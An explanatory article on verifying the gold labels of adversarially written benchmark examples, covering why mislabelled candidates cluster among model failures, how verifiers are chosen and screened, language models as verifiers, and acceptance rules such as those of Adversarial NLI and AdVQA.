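# Confirming the labels of adversarially written benchmark examples: how many verifiers are needed and what to do when they disagree

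## Why an example that fools a model needs its label confirmed

A benchmark is a set of test examples with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. An example's gold label is the answer they count as correct when scoring a model. In older benchmarks, people collect the examples first and test models on them afterwards. In adversarial data collection, people test each example on a model as they write it. The writer decides what the right answer is and immediately sees the model's answer, then tries again if the two match or submits the example if they differ. The resulting test consists of examples a current model gets wrong, so it leaves room to measure progress when older tests no longer do.

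Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who describe a web platform for collecting adversarial examples in *Dynabench*, state the aim as an example that the target model misclassifies but another person does not. Software can check whether the model's prediction differs from the writer's label, but only other people can establish whether another person would get the example right.

In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a passage entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). In one example from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a worker received a passage that mentions the assassination of Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor. The worker had to write a statement that the passage entails, and wrote that another individual "laid waste to" Mora García. The model answered "neutral", and the worker guessed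 that it had not recognised the idiom.

The disagreement alone doesn't show which label is correct. A strict reader might object to "lay waste to" here, because people usually lay waste to cities or land. Nie and colleagues showed the passage and the statement to two more people. Both chose entailment, and the example went into the benchmark.

The writer is the person who composes an example to fool the model. A candidate is an example for which the model's answer differs from the writer's label and that nobody else has checked yet. A verifier is another person who judges the label, and a confirmation is a verifier's judgement that matches the writer's. The acceptance rule sets how many confirmations a candidate needs to enter the benchmark, and in what pattern. A false acceptance admits a candidate with a wrong label, and a false rejection excludes one with a correct label. The validated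 model error rate is the share of all submitted examples on which the model failed and verifiers confirmed the failure.

Researchers often summarise how well annotators agree with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an example, averaged over all examples, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree if everyone picked labels at random, using each label as often as the group did overall. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means full agreement. With three equally common labels, $P_e$ is one third, so a kappa of 0.7 means two annotators agree on 80% of examples. Nie and colleagues report values between 0.68 and 0.72 for the writer and the first two verifiers. They calculated these on examples that had already passed verification, so agreement on the raw candidates will have been lower.

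### Why wrong labels gather among candidates

Suppose writers mislabel 5% of their examples and a model is right 90% of the time. There are three possible labels. When the model errs, it picks either wrong label equally often, and its errors are independent of the writers' errors. Every example then falls into one of five groups.

| Writer's label | Model's answer | Share of all examples | Candidate? |
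| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | No |
| Right | Wrong | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | Yes, a true model failure |
| Wrong | Right | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | Yes, mislabelled |
| Wrong | The other wrong label | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | Yes, mislabelled |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | No |

An example becomes a candidate when the model's answer differs from the writer's label. The writers mislabelled 5% of examples. A correctly labelled example becomes a candidate only when the model is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. A mislabelled example becomes a candidate 95% of the time, because a correct answer also differs from the label. Candidates therefore make up 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.1425 of all examples, and 0.0475 are mislabelled, so one candidate in three has a wrong label.

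Writing $e$ for the writers' error rate and $m$ for the model's, the mislabelled share of candidates is

$$\frac{e\,(1 - m/2)}{e\,(1 - m/2) + (1 - e)\,m}$$

With $e$ fixed at 5%, a better model changes the outcome like this, per 10,000 examples written:

| Model accuracy | True failures | Mislabelled candidates | Mislabelled share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1,900 | 450 | 19% |
| 90% | 950 | 475 | 33% |
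| 95% | 475 | 488 | 51% |
| 98% | 190 | 495 | 72% |
| 99% | 95 | 498 | 84% |

As the model improves, the number of mislabelled candidates hardly changes, but the number of true failures falls. The two are about equal when the model makes errors as often as the writers do.

This makes each candidate harder to check, and it also means more writing per useful example. Before anyone checks the label, the odds are two to one that it is correct if the candidate fools the 90% model, but about 2.6 to one that it is wrong if the candidate fools the 98% model. If verifiers are equally reliable in both cases, their confirmations have to shift the odds about five times as far for the 98% model to leave the same share of wrong labels in the benchmark.

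The assumed 5% is not pessimistic. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, had four more people label 56,951 of their pairs and took as gold any label with at least three of the five votes. The gold label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of pairs, and in another 2.0% no label got three votes. Some of those majorities may have been wrong, but these writers were not trying to fool a model, which could make labeling errors more likely. The model accuracy in the formula is accuracy on what writers submit, which should be lower than the model's score on an ordinary test because writers look for weak spots.

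The weakest assumption is that the two kinds of error are unrelated. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect directly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with no adversarial writers involved. Guo ran 103 image classifiers over 50,000 photographs that people had relabelled twice, kept the ones that various groups of classifiers got wrong, and counted the wrong labels among them. The paper calculates the share of kept images with a wrong label as $\theta = \pi c / f$, where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $c$ is the share of wrongly labelled images that are kept, and $f$ is the share of all images that are kept. The formula gives the same result as the worked example, since 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.1425 is one third.

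On real images, however, $c$ for a single classifier is typically about 0.53, not 0.95. Classifiers often repeat the label's mistake, plausibly because they learned from labels made in the same way. Using 0.5 instead of 0.95 lowers the share in the example from 33% to 21%, and at 98% accuracy from 72% to 57%. The figures above are therefore probably too high for a model that tends to make the same mistakes as the writers, but the share still rises with accuracy.

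Guo found wrong labels on 11.1% of all images, on 28% of those that one common classifier missed, and on 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the main group missed. Wrong labels can be common among missed images even when they are rare in the whole set. CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, has wrong labels on only 0.8% of its test images. The strictest filters built from its most accurate classifiers kept 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled.

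Flawed questions and labels also account for many of language models' apparent errors on some tests that weren't written to fool them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples of older benchmarks on which models already scored well. On eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, flawed questions or labels accounted for at least three quarters of the models' apparent errors. On a set of pronoun puzzles the figure was only 10%, because few of those questions were flawed and models still missed a fair number of the sound ones. A strong model's apparent errors therefore can't all be dismissed as noise, and someone has to check them.

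Some evidence suggests that checking examples works. Guo expected AdVQA, a set of questions about images that people wrote to fool models, to have more disputed answers than the ordinary set VQA v2. An answer counts as disputed here when fewer than half of ten annotators gave it. AdVQA had a smaller share of disputed answers, 10.5% against 19.2%. Its builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid, and Guo suggested this as an explanation after seeing the result.

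### What a failed confirmation can mean

When a verifier's label differs from the writer's, the obvious explanation is that the writer was wrong. Vendrow and colleagues give a clear example from a set of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, the solver is told that they had 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, given some further quantities, and asked how many bags they had. The listed answer is 2. A model that answers 14 is marked wrong, even though any number of careful verifiers would agree with it.

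Other examples have no single correct answer. One passage in *Adversarial NLI* defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The statement to be judged is that melee weapons are good for both kinds of fighting. The writer chose contradiction, two verifiers agreed, and a third chose neutral. Contradiction is reasonable if the contrast means that melee weapons are no use at range, but that isn't quite explicit in the passage, so neutral is defensible too. Asking fifty more people would show how opinion divides, but it wouldn't make either reading wrong.

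Filtering by model failure collects ambiguous examples for much the same reason that it collects wrong labels. The model can disagree with the writer when both answers are defensible. The derivation divides examples only into true failures and label errors, so it leaves out ambiguous ones, which are common. Among the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers missed, a further 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so another answer could be reasonable. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of failure a benchmark builder wants. Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 questions from the fourteen text benchmarks as badly written, including ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete ones, and corrected the labels of only 26.

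The remaining possibility is that the verifier made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect such mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 inference examples and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written each one. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

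In one example, the passage says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as five dollars. One annotator had marked this as entailed. On rereading, all four annotators, including the one who had written the reason for that label, rejected it. If that annotator had been verifying a correctly labelled candidate, a similar lapse in attention would have left a good example with one fewer confirmation.

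By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (about 15%) were errors. The examples came from a pool chosen for disagreement, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary data. After the errors were removed, each example still had 1.5 accepted labels on average, so the votes contained both errors and legitimate differences. The two can be hard to tell apart. Another annotator had labeled the preprint statement a contradiction and later withdrew the reason, but two colleagues still judged that reason sound.

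A builder cannot tell from one dissenting vote which of these cases applies, but each calls for different treatment. The builder should correct or drop a wrong label, and should keep an example when only the verifier erred. An ambiguous example arguably should not have a single gold label.

### From crowd workers to experts

Between about 2019 and 2022, the typical writer was a crowd worker paid online, and the typical model they tried to fool was a classifier with a few labels or a system that picks answers out of a text. Kiela and colleagues began with four such tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Validated model error rates ranged from 33% to 44%, so fooling a model was still fairly easy. The team expected validation to cost more as models improved, and thought expert linguists would become essential as writers. In *Adversarial NLI*,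 the share of claimed model errors that verifiers confirmed had already fallen from about 62% in the first round to about half in the third, which used stronger models.

Benchmark builders have since turned to specialists, who write questions that the leading models of the day fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of academic questions, was built this way. An apparent model error on such questions is more likely to come from a faulty answer key, because the models are better and a wrong key is harder to spot. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine 98 of the exam's physics questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They traced 86 to a faulty question or reference answer and 4 to the grading, which left 8 real model errors. The faults include ambiguity and missing assumptions as well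 as wrong answers. These questions had been filtered twice, since models had failed them before the exam came out and a much later model failed them again.

Comparing the model's answer with the writer's can itself go wrong when answers are free-form, such as formulas, whereas a disagreement is easy to see when there are only three labels. On PHYBench, another physics benchmark, 40 of the 56 apparent failures that Ansari and colleagues audited were correct answers that the scoring software had rejected, in one case because the model left a square root in the denominator. It is also difficult to find people who can check such answers. For CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the team audited only 56 of 70 because it lacked time and experts in the right subfields.

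## Choosing the verifiers and what they are shown

Most careful readers can tell whether a restaurant review is positive, while few people can check a research-level physics problem. Benchmark builders therefore usually hire crowd workers to verify everyday material like reviews, and must decide what to show them, what to ask them, and how to notice the ones who aren't reading.

Four projects made these choices differently. For *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers write language inference examples over twenty rounds and updated the model after each round. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a sentiment analysis dataset that combines sentences from online reviews with sentences workers wrote to fool a model. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced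 AdVQA, the set of questions about images that Guo compared with VQA v2. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures.

| Project | Verifiers | What they see | What they do | Way to reject or pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace and colleagues | Crowd workers, no writers | Passage and statement | Pick one of two labels | Flag the example as "bad" |
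| Potts and colleagues | Crowd workers | Sentence | Pick one of four labels | None, but "mixed sentiment" is a label |
| Sheng and colleagues, first check | New crowd workers | Image, question, model's answer | Judge whether the model is right | Mark the question invalid |
| Sheng and colleagues, second check | Ten crowd workers | Image and question | Give their own answer | Answer "unanswerable" |
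| Quaye and colleagues | Trained safety raters | Prompt and image | Rate safety and name the harm | Answer "unsure" |

### Crowd workers, trained raters and experts

Crowd workers cost little. Potts and colleagues paid 25 cents for labelling ten sentences, so five labels for one sentence came to about 12.5 cents. Workers can be accurate on ordinary material. Wallace and colleagues had researchers write 1,000 inference examples for a test set, dropped 21 based on a first batch of worker labels, and collected five more labels for each of the rest. A single label was correct 93.2% of the time. The researchers hadn't written these examples to fool a model, so the same workers would probably do worse on adversarial candidates.

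Adversarial Nibbler ran on Dynabench, where participants usually check each other's submissions. Quaye and colleagues thought it would be unethical to make people look at other contestants' violent or sexual images as a condition of taking part, so they recruited 14 professional raters with training in safety annotation and access to support. Five of these raters judged each of the 1,518 submissions, at about five minutes per example. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the raters are probably much less diverse than the 88 people who submitted.

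This may have affected the results. Contestants marked 821 images as sexually explicit, and at least three raters put 769 images in that category. Contestants marked 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, and at least three raters agreed on only 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds heavily influence what they see as a stereotype. If so, a contestant who belongs to the group in the picture may recognise a real failure that most of the raters miss. Or contestants may have used the category too freely. The votes don't show which explanation is right, and adding more raters from the same pool wouldn't help much.

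Experts have served as verifiers mainly where the writers were experts too. In a 2022 contest run by a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC), each team wrote 100 questions that a model had to answer by selecting text from a short passage. According to the workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), an expert validator then checked the questions, and the team with the highest validated model error rate won. Each question had to have only one valid answer in the passage and could not depend on specialist knowledge. Teams also had to explain each question that fooled the model.

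The leading team, from the University of Texas at Austin, fooled the model with 62% of its questions (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022, *longhorns at DADC 2022*). A team of three people with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing got credit for 47 of its 100 questions (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022, *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*). Both figures are from before the expert validation, so they show that skilled writers could often fool a strong model, but not how many of the questions an independent expert accepted.

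### Blind and sighted verification

A verifier works blind if they label the example without seeing the writer's label, and sighted if they see the label and say whether it is right. Wallace and colleagues used blind verification, which makes a confirmation much stronger evidence. A blind verifier who picks one of three labels at random, without reading the example, confirms the writer's label a third of the time, while a sighted verifier who always clicks "yes" confirms every label, including the wrong ones.

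Careful people can also be too accepting. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) tested sighted checking on entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. People verified existing links, some from the dataset's labels and some from models, and accepted the models' links about as often as the dataset's, or more often. The dataset may have contained many mistakes, or people may tend to accept any plausible link they are shown. Either way, someone who accepts a label might also have accepted the model's answer, and verifying an adversarial candidate requires telling the two apart.

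Sighted verification is still useful for hard questions, because it is often easier to follow a solution than to find one. A verifier who would have got the question wrong can sometimes check the answer, whereas blind verification could exclude a good example because the verifier made a mistake. A builder who needs sighted checks could show the writer's answer and the model's answer in random order, without saying whose is whose, and let the verifier accept one, both or neither. If the verifier accepts both, the example is probably ambiguous.

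### Picking a label, judging the model or answering afresh

Picking from a short list works well for inference or sentiment, where comparing two answers is trivial, but questions about images have no such list. AdVQA's question writers didn't supply an answer and only reported that the model's answer was wrong. Two new workers then judged the model's answer, and a third broke ties. They confirmed 28,522 of 33,074 claimed failures, or 86%. Verifiers of *Adversarial NLI* confirmed only between half and 62%, perhaps partly because it is easier to spot a wrong answer than to choose the right label, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

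Judging the model's answer shows whether the model failed, but it doesn't produce a gold label. Sheng and colleagues therefore collected ten new answers to each accepted question. The original model scored 10.3% against these answers on the test set, even though verifiers had already judged its answers wrong. It scored about 0.1% on questions where all ten people agreed. Its score came almost entirely from questions where people's answers varied and some matched the model's, so it is less clear that the model had failed on those questions.

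A model can fail on a question whose label is doubtful, as an example from Kovatchev and colleagues shows. The passage says that the composer Aaron Copland was excited to be close to the music of Ravel, Roussel and Satie, "as well as Les six", a group for which it names three members. It adds that Webern, Berg and Bartók also impressed him. The team asked which nine composers Copland was excited to be close to. The model listed only Ravel, Roussel and Satie, which is wrong on any reading. The team's answer has nine names because it adds the three named members of Les Six and then Webern, Berg and Bartók. But Les Six had six members, so the first three composers and the full group already make nine, and the passage doesn't quite say that Copland was excited to be close to the last three. A verifier who judged only the model's answer would correctly confirm the failure but miss the problem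 with the label.

When people write their own answers, a person or a program has to decide whether two answers match. Dynabench used an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer with the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's. It counted the model as correct if the score was above 40%. Romero Diaz and colleagues asked what a film producer was working on. The right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The platform accepted this answer because it scores over 70%, even though it names the wrong film.

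The writers judged that the platform missed 10 real failures in their 100 questions. It also credited them with 2 failures that came from their own mistakes in selecting the answer. Verifiers can catch wrongly credited failures, because those questions become candidates. Missed failures would normally never reach a verifier, because the software records no disagreement, so the contest's organisers let writers dispute a verdict by including a marker word in their explanation.

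### Giving verifiers a way to reject an example

Some examples have no right label. The writer may have made a typing error, or asked what "the person" is doing in a picture of several people. A verifier who has to choose a label for such an example will guess, and the guess sometimes matches the writer's label.

Sheng and colleagues asked their verifiers whether each question was valid, meaning that the image was necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" fails because nobody needs a picture to answer it. Some unsuitable questions still got through. Among AdVQA questions that don't call for a yes, a no or a number, the most common answer in the next stage was "unanswerable". A system that always gave this answer would score about 9% on them.

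*DynaSent* similarly let verifiers label a sentence "mixed sentiment". The model could only answer positive, negative or neutral, so many writers fooled it with sentences that were partly positive and partly negative. At least three of the five verifiers chose "mixed" for 4% of the training sentences from real reviews, but for 18% of the training sentences that workers wrote to fool the model. Without that option, verifiers would have had to give thousands of these sentences a label that didn't fit, and some would have entered the benchmark as model failures.

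### Keeping writers and verifiers apart

Letting writers verify each other's work is convenient because they already know the task, but Wallace and colleagues ruled it out so that workers wouldn't pick up ideas from each other's statements. Writers who have learned the same tricks may also misread examples in the same ways. If their pay depends on confirmations, they have an interest in everyone approving examples easily. In a contest like the 2022 shared task, teams would instead gain by rejecting their rivals' questions.

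Questions still need outside verification after the team that wrote them has discussed them. When several members of the Texas team were present, they submitted only questions on which everyone agreed. But they had worked out each question and its intended answer together, so they already knew that answer when they agreed, and they wanted the question to succeed.

A wrong label is the easiest way to "fool" a good model, so a bonus for every disagreement between writer and model would reward careless or dishonest labelling. Paying bonuses only for confirmed examples reduces this incentive. Wallace and colleagues paid the bonus only if the example fooled the model and then passed verification. Potts and colleagues paid writers 30 cents per task and another 30 cents for each confirmed failure.

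Adversarial Nibbler gave contestants 0.2 points for each of the five raters who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe. An example that divided the raters still earned points, so contestants had less reason to avoid contested kinds of harm than under an all-or-nothing bonus. But any scheme that ties writers' rewards to verifiers' judgments teaches writers to predict what the verifiers will accept, so a narrow pool of verifiers can influence what people write.

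### Screening workers

Most benchmark builders first check a worker's record on the crowdsourcing platform. Wallace and colleagues required 100 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate. *Models in the Loop* (2021), on AI tools that help crowd workers write questions, required its writers to have 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 98%. A separate group of workers then validated each question three times, and the researchers removed all examples from writers whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. Approval rates cover all kinds of work, so they are weak evidence that someone understands a particular labelling task.

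A qualification test is more direct. Wallace and colleagues asked workers to label five inference examples correctly in a row. With two labels, someone who guesses passes one time in 32. A worker who is right 93% of the time passes on the first try about 70% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time passes about a third of the time. The test keeps out guessers much better than it keeps out mediocre verifiers. Potts and colleagues gave their writers eight comprehension questions and up to five attempts, which checks whether people have read the instructions.

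People can pass a test and then stop paying attention, so some builders hide questions with known answers in the normal work. AdVQA occasionally did this with handmade questions that had a single clear answer. In Adversarial Nibbler, such questions made up 10% of each rater's items. Raters averaged 92% on whether images were safe, and none fell below the required 85%. They averaged 82% on whether prompts were safe, and one rater scored below 75%. Quaye and colleagues reviewed this rater's work and found that the rater had chosen "unsure" more often and seemed to be working carefully. They treated the ratings as expected disagreement and kept them.

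*DynaSent* compared verifiers with each other instead. After each batch of 3,000 to 5,000 sentences, Potts and colleagues calculated how often each worker disagreed with the majority. They removed anyone who did so more than 80% of the time and had others relabel that person's sentences. If a sentence then had more than five labels, they kept those from the workers who agreed most with the majority. They had the impression that the labels improved substantially. They didn't know why the removed workers had disagreed, but thought the causes might include inattention, poor reading, misunderstanding or "a genuinely different perspective".

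The 80% threshold is very lenient. Someone who picks among four labels at random disagrees with the majority about 75% of the time. Over 45 sentences, the median number per worker in the final first-round data, such a person would cross the threshold only about one time in six. The rule is better at catching people who are systematically wrong, for instance because they have confused two labels. It is unlikely to catch people with reasonable differences of opinion, who would hardly disagree with the majority on four out of five restaurant reviews.

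Keeping only the labels of the workers who agree most often with the others is riskier. Suppose four of seven people label a borderline sentence "negative" and three label it "mixed". People who tend to notice mixed feelings will have slightly worse agreement records if they are usually in the minority. Dropping the two workers with the worst records could therefore change the vote from four to three to four to one. The sentence would then look clear enough for *DynaSent*'s test set, although nobody had changed their mind. The builder can't detect this from agreement statistics on the remaining labels, because those labels were chosen partly for their agreement.

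Removing dissenters improves labels when the dissenters are careless, but it creates false agreement when they are reading an ambiguous sentence differently. Builders can tell these cases apart more reliably by judging workers on questions with obvious answers than on the candidate examples. They can also ask a dissenter to label the same items again later. Someone with a different but stable reading will mostly repeat their earlier labels, while someone clicking at random will not.

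### Language models as verifiers

A language model can label thousands of candidates in an afternoon. Builders mainly use models to flag suspicious labels for people to review, or to label the easy items and pass the rest to people. Both uses depend on how reliably agreement between models indicates that a label is correct.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues reused three vision-language models' saved answers to MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable model answer was the same and differed from the gold label. The team treats these only as candidates for human review, because the models often make the same mistakes. When two models both disagreed with the gold label, they chose the same option in 64 to 74% of cases, compared with 26 or 27% when the answers were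 shuffled between questions.

Part of that overlap probably comes from wrong labels, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question also count as choosing the same wrong option. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, for people as well as models. These three models are all small or cheap, but Degtiarev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues which found that models' errors correlate across companies and model sizes.

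Software can also leak the gold label to the models, which defeats blind verification. An earlier version of the audit code filled in some model answers from the benchmark's labels. When the team fixed this, the number of unanimous conflicts rose elevenfold.

Shared mistakes matter most when the verifying model resembles the one the writer fooled. In the earlier example, 10,000 written examples and a model that is 90% accurate gave 950 real failures and 475 mislabelled candidates. If a second model with the same accuracy checks these, and its errors are unrelated to the first model's, it contradicts the writer on 95 of the real failures and 451 of the mislabelled candidates. A label it contradicts has an 83% chance of being wrong, up from 33% before the check.

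Now suppose the second model is closely related to the first and fails on 60% of the examples that fooled it. The second model contradicts the writer on 570 real failures and, as before, about 451 mislabelled candidates, so a contradicted candidate has only a 44% chance of being mislabelled. A builder who dropped every contradicted candidate would lose 60% of the real failures, including the ones that expose a weakness common to both models. The remaining examples would over-represent quirks of the first model. The related model's confirmations are still useful, because only about 6% of the candidates it confirms are mislabelled, compared with about 3% for an unrelated model.

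High agreement between models can therefore be misleading. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, gave six language models and 34 crowd workers the same instructions for labelling posts about the 2024 US election as conspiracy, satire, hate speech and so on. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The best combinations of models reached 0.70 on average, and the best sets of human labels 0.62. The models still found only 68% of the posts that people had marked as satire, compared with 90% of those marked as speculation.

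Using both the models' agreement and their stated confidence works better. In *TRAE*, Lee and Kim (2026) had three models from different companies sort sentences from corporate reports into environmental, social, governance or irrelevant. Each model alone matched the expert labels about 80% of the time, and when all three agreed, they matched 87% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the unanimous answers would have been wrong less than 2% of the time, so either the models shared many mistakes or the experts' labels were often debatable.

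When Lee and Kim also required a stated confidence of at least 0.90 for each decision, agreement with the experts rose to 94.6%, but only 42% of the sentences qualified. With a looser confidence requirement, the models could label 82% of the sentences, at 86.9% agreement. A stronger model could label the remaining sentences by weighing the other models' arguments, but overall agreement then fell to about 83%, so those sentences still needed people to label them.

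For a new dataset of about 20,000 sentences, Lee and Kim estimated that labelling everything by hand would cost $511 and take seven to eight weeks. Under the strict setting, experts reviewed 49% of the training sentences, which cut the estimated cost by 54%. Under a looser setting, they reviewed 12.7%, which cut it by 84%. A fully automated run cost about $107 in model fees. If similar fees are added to the wages, the savings shrink to roughly 33% and 63%. But the estimate assumes ordinary annotators' wages of about 2.5 cents per sentence. Experts cost far more, so the fees would reduce the percentage saved by much less.

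The experts in this design saw the models' labels and reasons before deciding. Lee and Kim noticed that fully automated labels did almost as well as expert-reviewed ones on the new dataset, and that the gap was smaller than on an older dataset that experts had labelled without help. They suggest that working with the models helped align the criteria for borderline sentences. The experts may also have deferred to the models, which is the usual risk when verifiers see the labels first.

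These savings may not carry over to adversarial benchmarks. Most sentences in a corporate report are easy to classify, and models that agree confidently about them are usually right. Adversarial candidates come from a search for examples that a model gets wrong, often confidently. If related models make the same mistake, they will confidently agree on the wrong answer, and the routing rule will accept it without human review. A builder can still use models to decide which candidates people should check first, but shouldn't let agreement among models overturn a writer's label without a human check.

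## Setting the rule for accepting an example

Once verifiers have judged a candidate, the acceptance rule determines whether it enters the benchmark. For the melee weapons statement, two verifiers chose contradiction, as the writer did, and one chose neutral. The statement passes if the rule requires one match or a majority. If the rule requires four matches out of five, two more verifiers would have to judge the statement, and it would pass only if both chose contradiction.

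### One matching answer out of three

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) uses one of the most lenient published rules. Crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answer in the text, and they kept trying until a model chose a clearly different answer. Three other workers then answered each question, and it passed if at least one of their answers matched the writer's.

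| Model in the loop | How often writers fooled it | Questions that passed | Word overlap between a random verifier's answer and the writer's (test set) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 87.95% | 78.5% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.41% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.63% | 73.7% |

As the model improved, the share of questions that failed the rule rose from 12% to 17%. This would be expected if wrong labels make up more of the candidates when the model is better. But the questions also became harder for people (last column), so verifiers probably missed more correct answers too. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that poor questions become harder to tell from difficult ones, and that their rule inevitably throws out some valid questions.

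One match is better evidence here than it would be in a task with three labels. If three people guess among three labels, at least one will match the writer's label about 70% of the time, but people who haven't understood a passage will rarely highlight the writer's words by luck. The rule's weakness is that it ignores the other two answers. Writers had to ask questions with only one valid answer in the passage, yet a question passes even if the other two verifiers agree with each other on a different answer.

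The team applied this rule only to the development and test questions, about 2,000 per model. For the 10,000 training questions per model, they mostly checked the writers instead. After a writer had completed $n$ tasks, the team read $\lfloor 5 \log_{10} n + 1 \rfloor$ of them, which is 6 of the first 10 and 11 of the first 100. If a writer's success rate fell below 80%, the team barred the writer and discarded all their work. They also discarded everything from writers whose questions failed the verifiers' test more than half the time.

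### Two confirmations and a tie-breaker

A more common rule requires a majority of up to three verifiers. Sheng and colleagues used such a rule for AdVQA. A third person broke ties, which always produced a majority because the model's answer could only be right or wrong. At least two people also had to consider the question valid. Writers claimed to have fooled the model with 43.7% of 75,669 questions, and validation lowered that rate to 37.7%.

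With three labels, a third verifier can disagree with both of the others. Nie and colleagues distinguish five outcomes for *Adversarial NLI* in an appendix:

| Outcome | Model's answer | Verifiers' votes | Where the example goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Same as the writer's label | None | Training data only |
| B1 | Different | The first two confirm the writer's label | Training, development or test data |
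| B2 | Different | One of the first two confirms, and so does the third | Training, development or test data |
| C | Different | Two agree with each other on another label | Training data only |
| D | Different | No two agree | Nowhere |

Nie and colleagues write in the main text that they discard an example if the writer and the verifiers still disagree after the third vote, but also that verifiers can overrule the writer, and both can't apply to the same example. According to the appendix, they discard only examples with outcome D. When two verifiers agree on a label other than the writer's, they overrule the writer and the example stays in the training data.

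Suppose the writer chose entailment, the first verifier agrees and the second chooses neutral. If the third chooses entailment, the result is B2, and the example can enter the test set. If the third chooses neutral, two verifiers have overruled the writer (C). If the third chooses contradiction, no two verifiers agree and the example is discarded (D), even though two of the four people chose entailment, because the writer's label doesn't count as a vote.

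Keeping overruled examples out of the test set makes sense because Nie and colleagues wanted to fill it with confirmed model failures, and an overruled example may not be one. Suppose the writer chose entailment and the model answered neutral. Verifiers who overrule the writer must have agreed on either neutral or contradiction, and if they agreed on neutral, the model was right.

The published agreement figures also reveal how often the third vote was needed. Every development and test example is either B1 or B2. In a B1 example, the writer and the first two verifiers form three pairs that all agree, while in a B2 example only one of the three pairs agrees. If $s$ is the share of B2 examples, the average pairwise agreement is

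$$P = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}s$$

The three labels are about equally common in these sets, so chance agreement is about one third. The first round's kappa of 0.721 then gives $P = 0.814$ and $s = 28\%$. The same calculation gives 31% for the second round and 32% for the third. The published rates at which verifiers agreed with the writer's label confirm these results. They are 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% for the three rounds, as expected if one of the first two verifiers dissented on 28%, 31% and 32% of the examples. So nearly a third of the examples in the last round's development and test sets were accepted on the third verifier's vote.

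### What the validated model error rate measures

Builders often use the validated model error rate to summarise how easily people can fool a model. It is the product of two shares:

$$\frac{\text{confirmed failures}}{\text{submitted examples}} = \frac{\text{candidates}}{\text{submitted examples}} \times \frac{\text{confirmed failures}}{\text{candidates}}$$

The model and the writers' skill largely determine how many submissions become candidates. The share of candidates that verifiers confirm depends on both the examples and the acceptance rule, so a stricter rule lowers the validated error rate even if the model hasn't changed.

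In *Adversarial NLI*, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of submissions, and the rate fell to 9.52% after verification. About half of the candidates were therefore unconfirmed, but these include ambiguous statements and correct labels that verifiers rejected by mistake, as well as wrong labels. Some wrong labels also pass because two verifiers make the same mistake as the writer. The gap between the two rates is therefore not a reliable measure of how many labels were wrong. Counting only the overruled examples isn't reliable either, since two careless verifiers can overrule a careful writer.

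The rate also depends on what counts as a submission. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, writers made an average of 3.4 attempts per context. One divided by 3.4 is 29%, close to the model's unverified error rate of 29.68%, so the published rates seem to count every attempt, including those the model labelled correctly. Kiela and colleagues later reported a validated rate of 33% for a collection only about 1,000 examples larger. They probably divided by the number of examples in the dataset, which leaves out most of the failed attempts. Much the same set of confirmed model errors can therefore give a rate of 10% or 33%.

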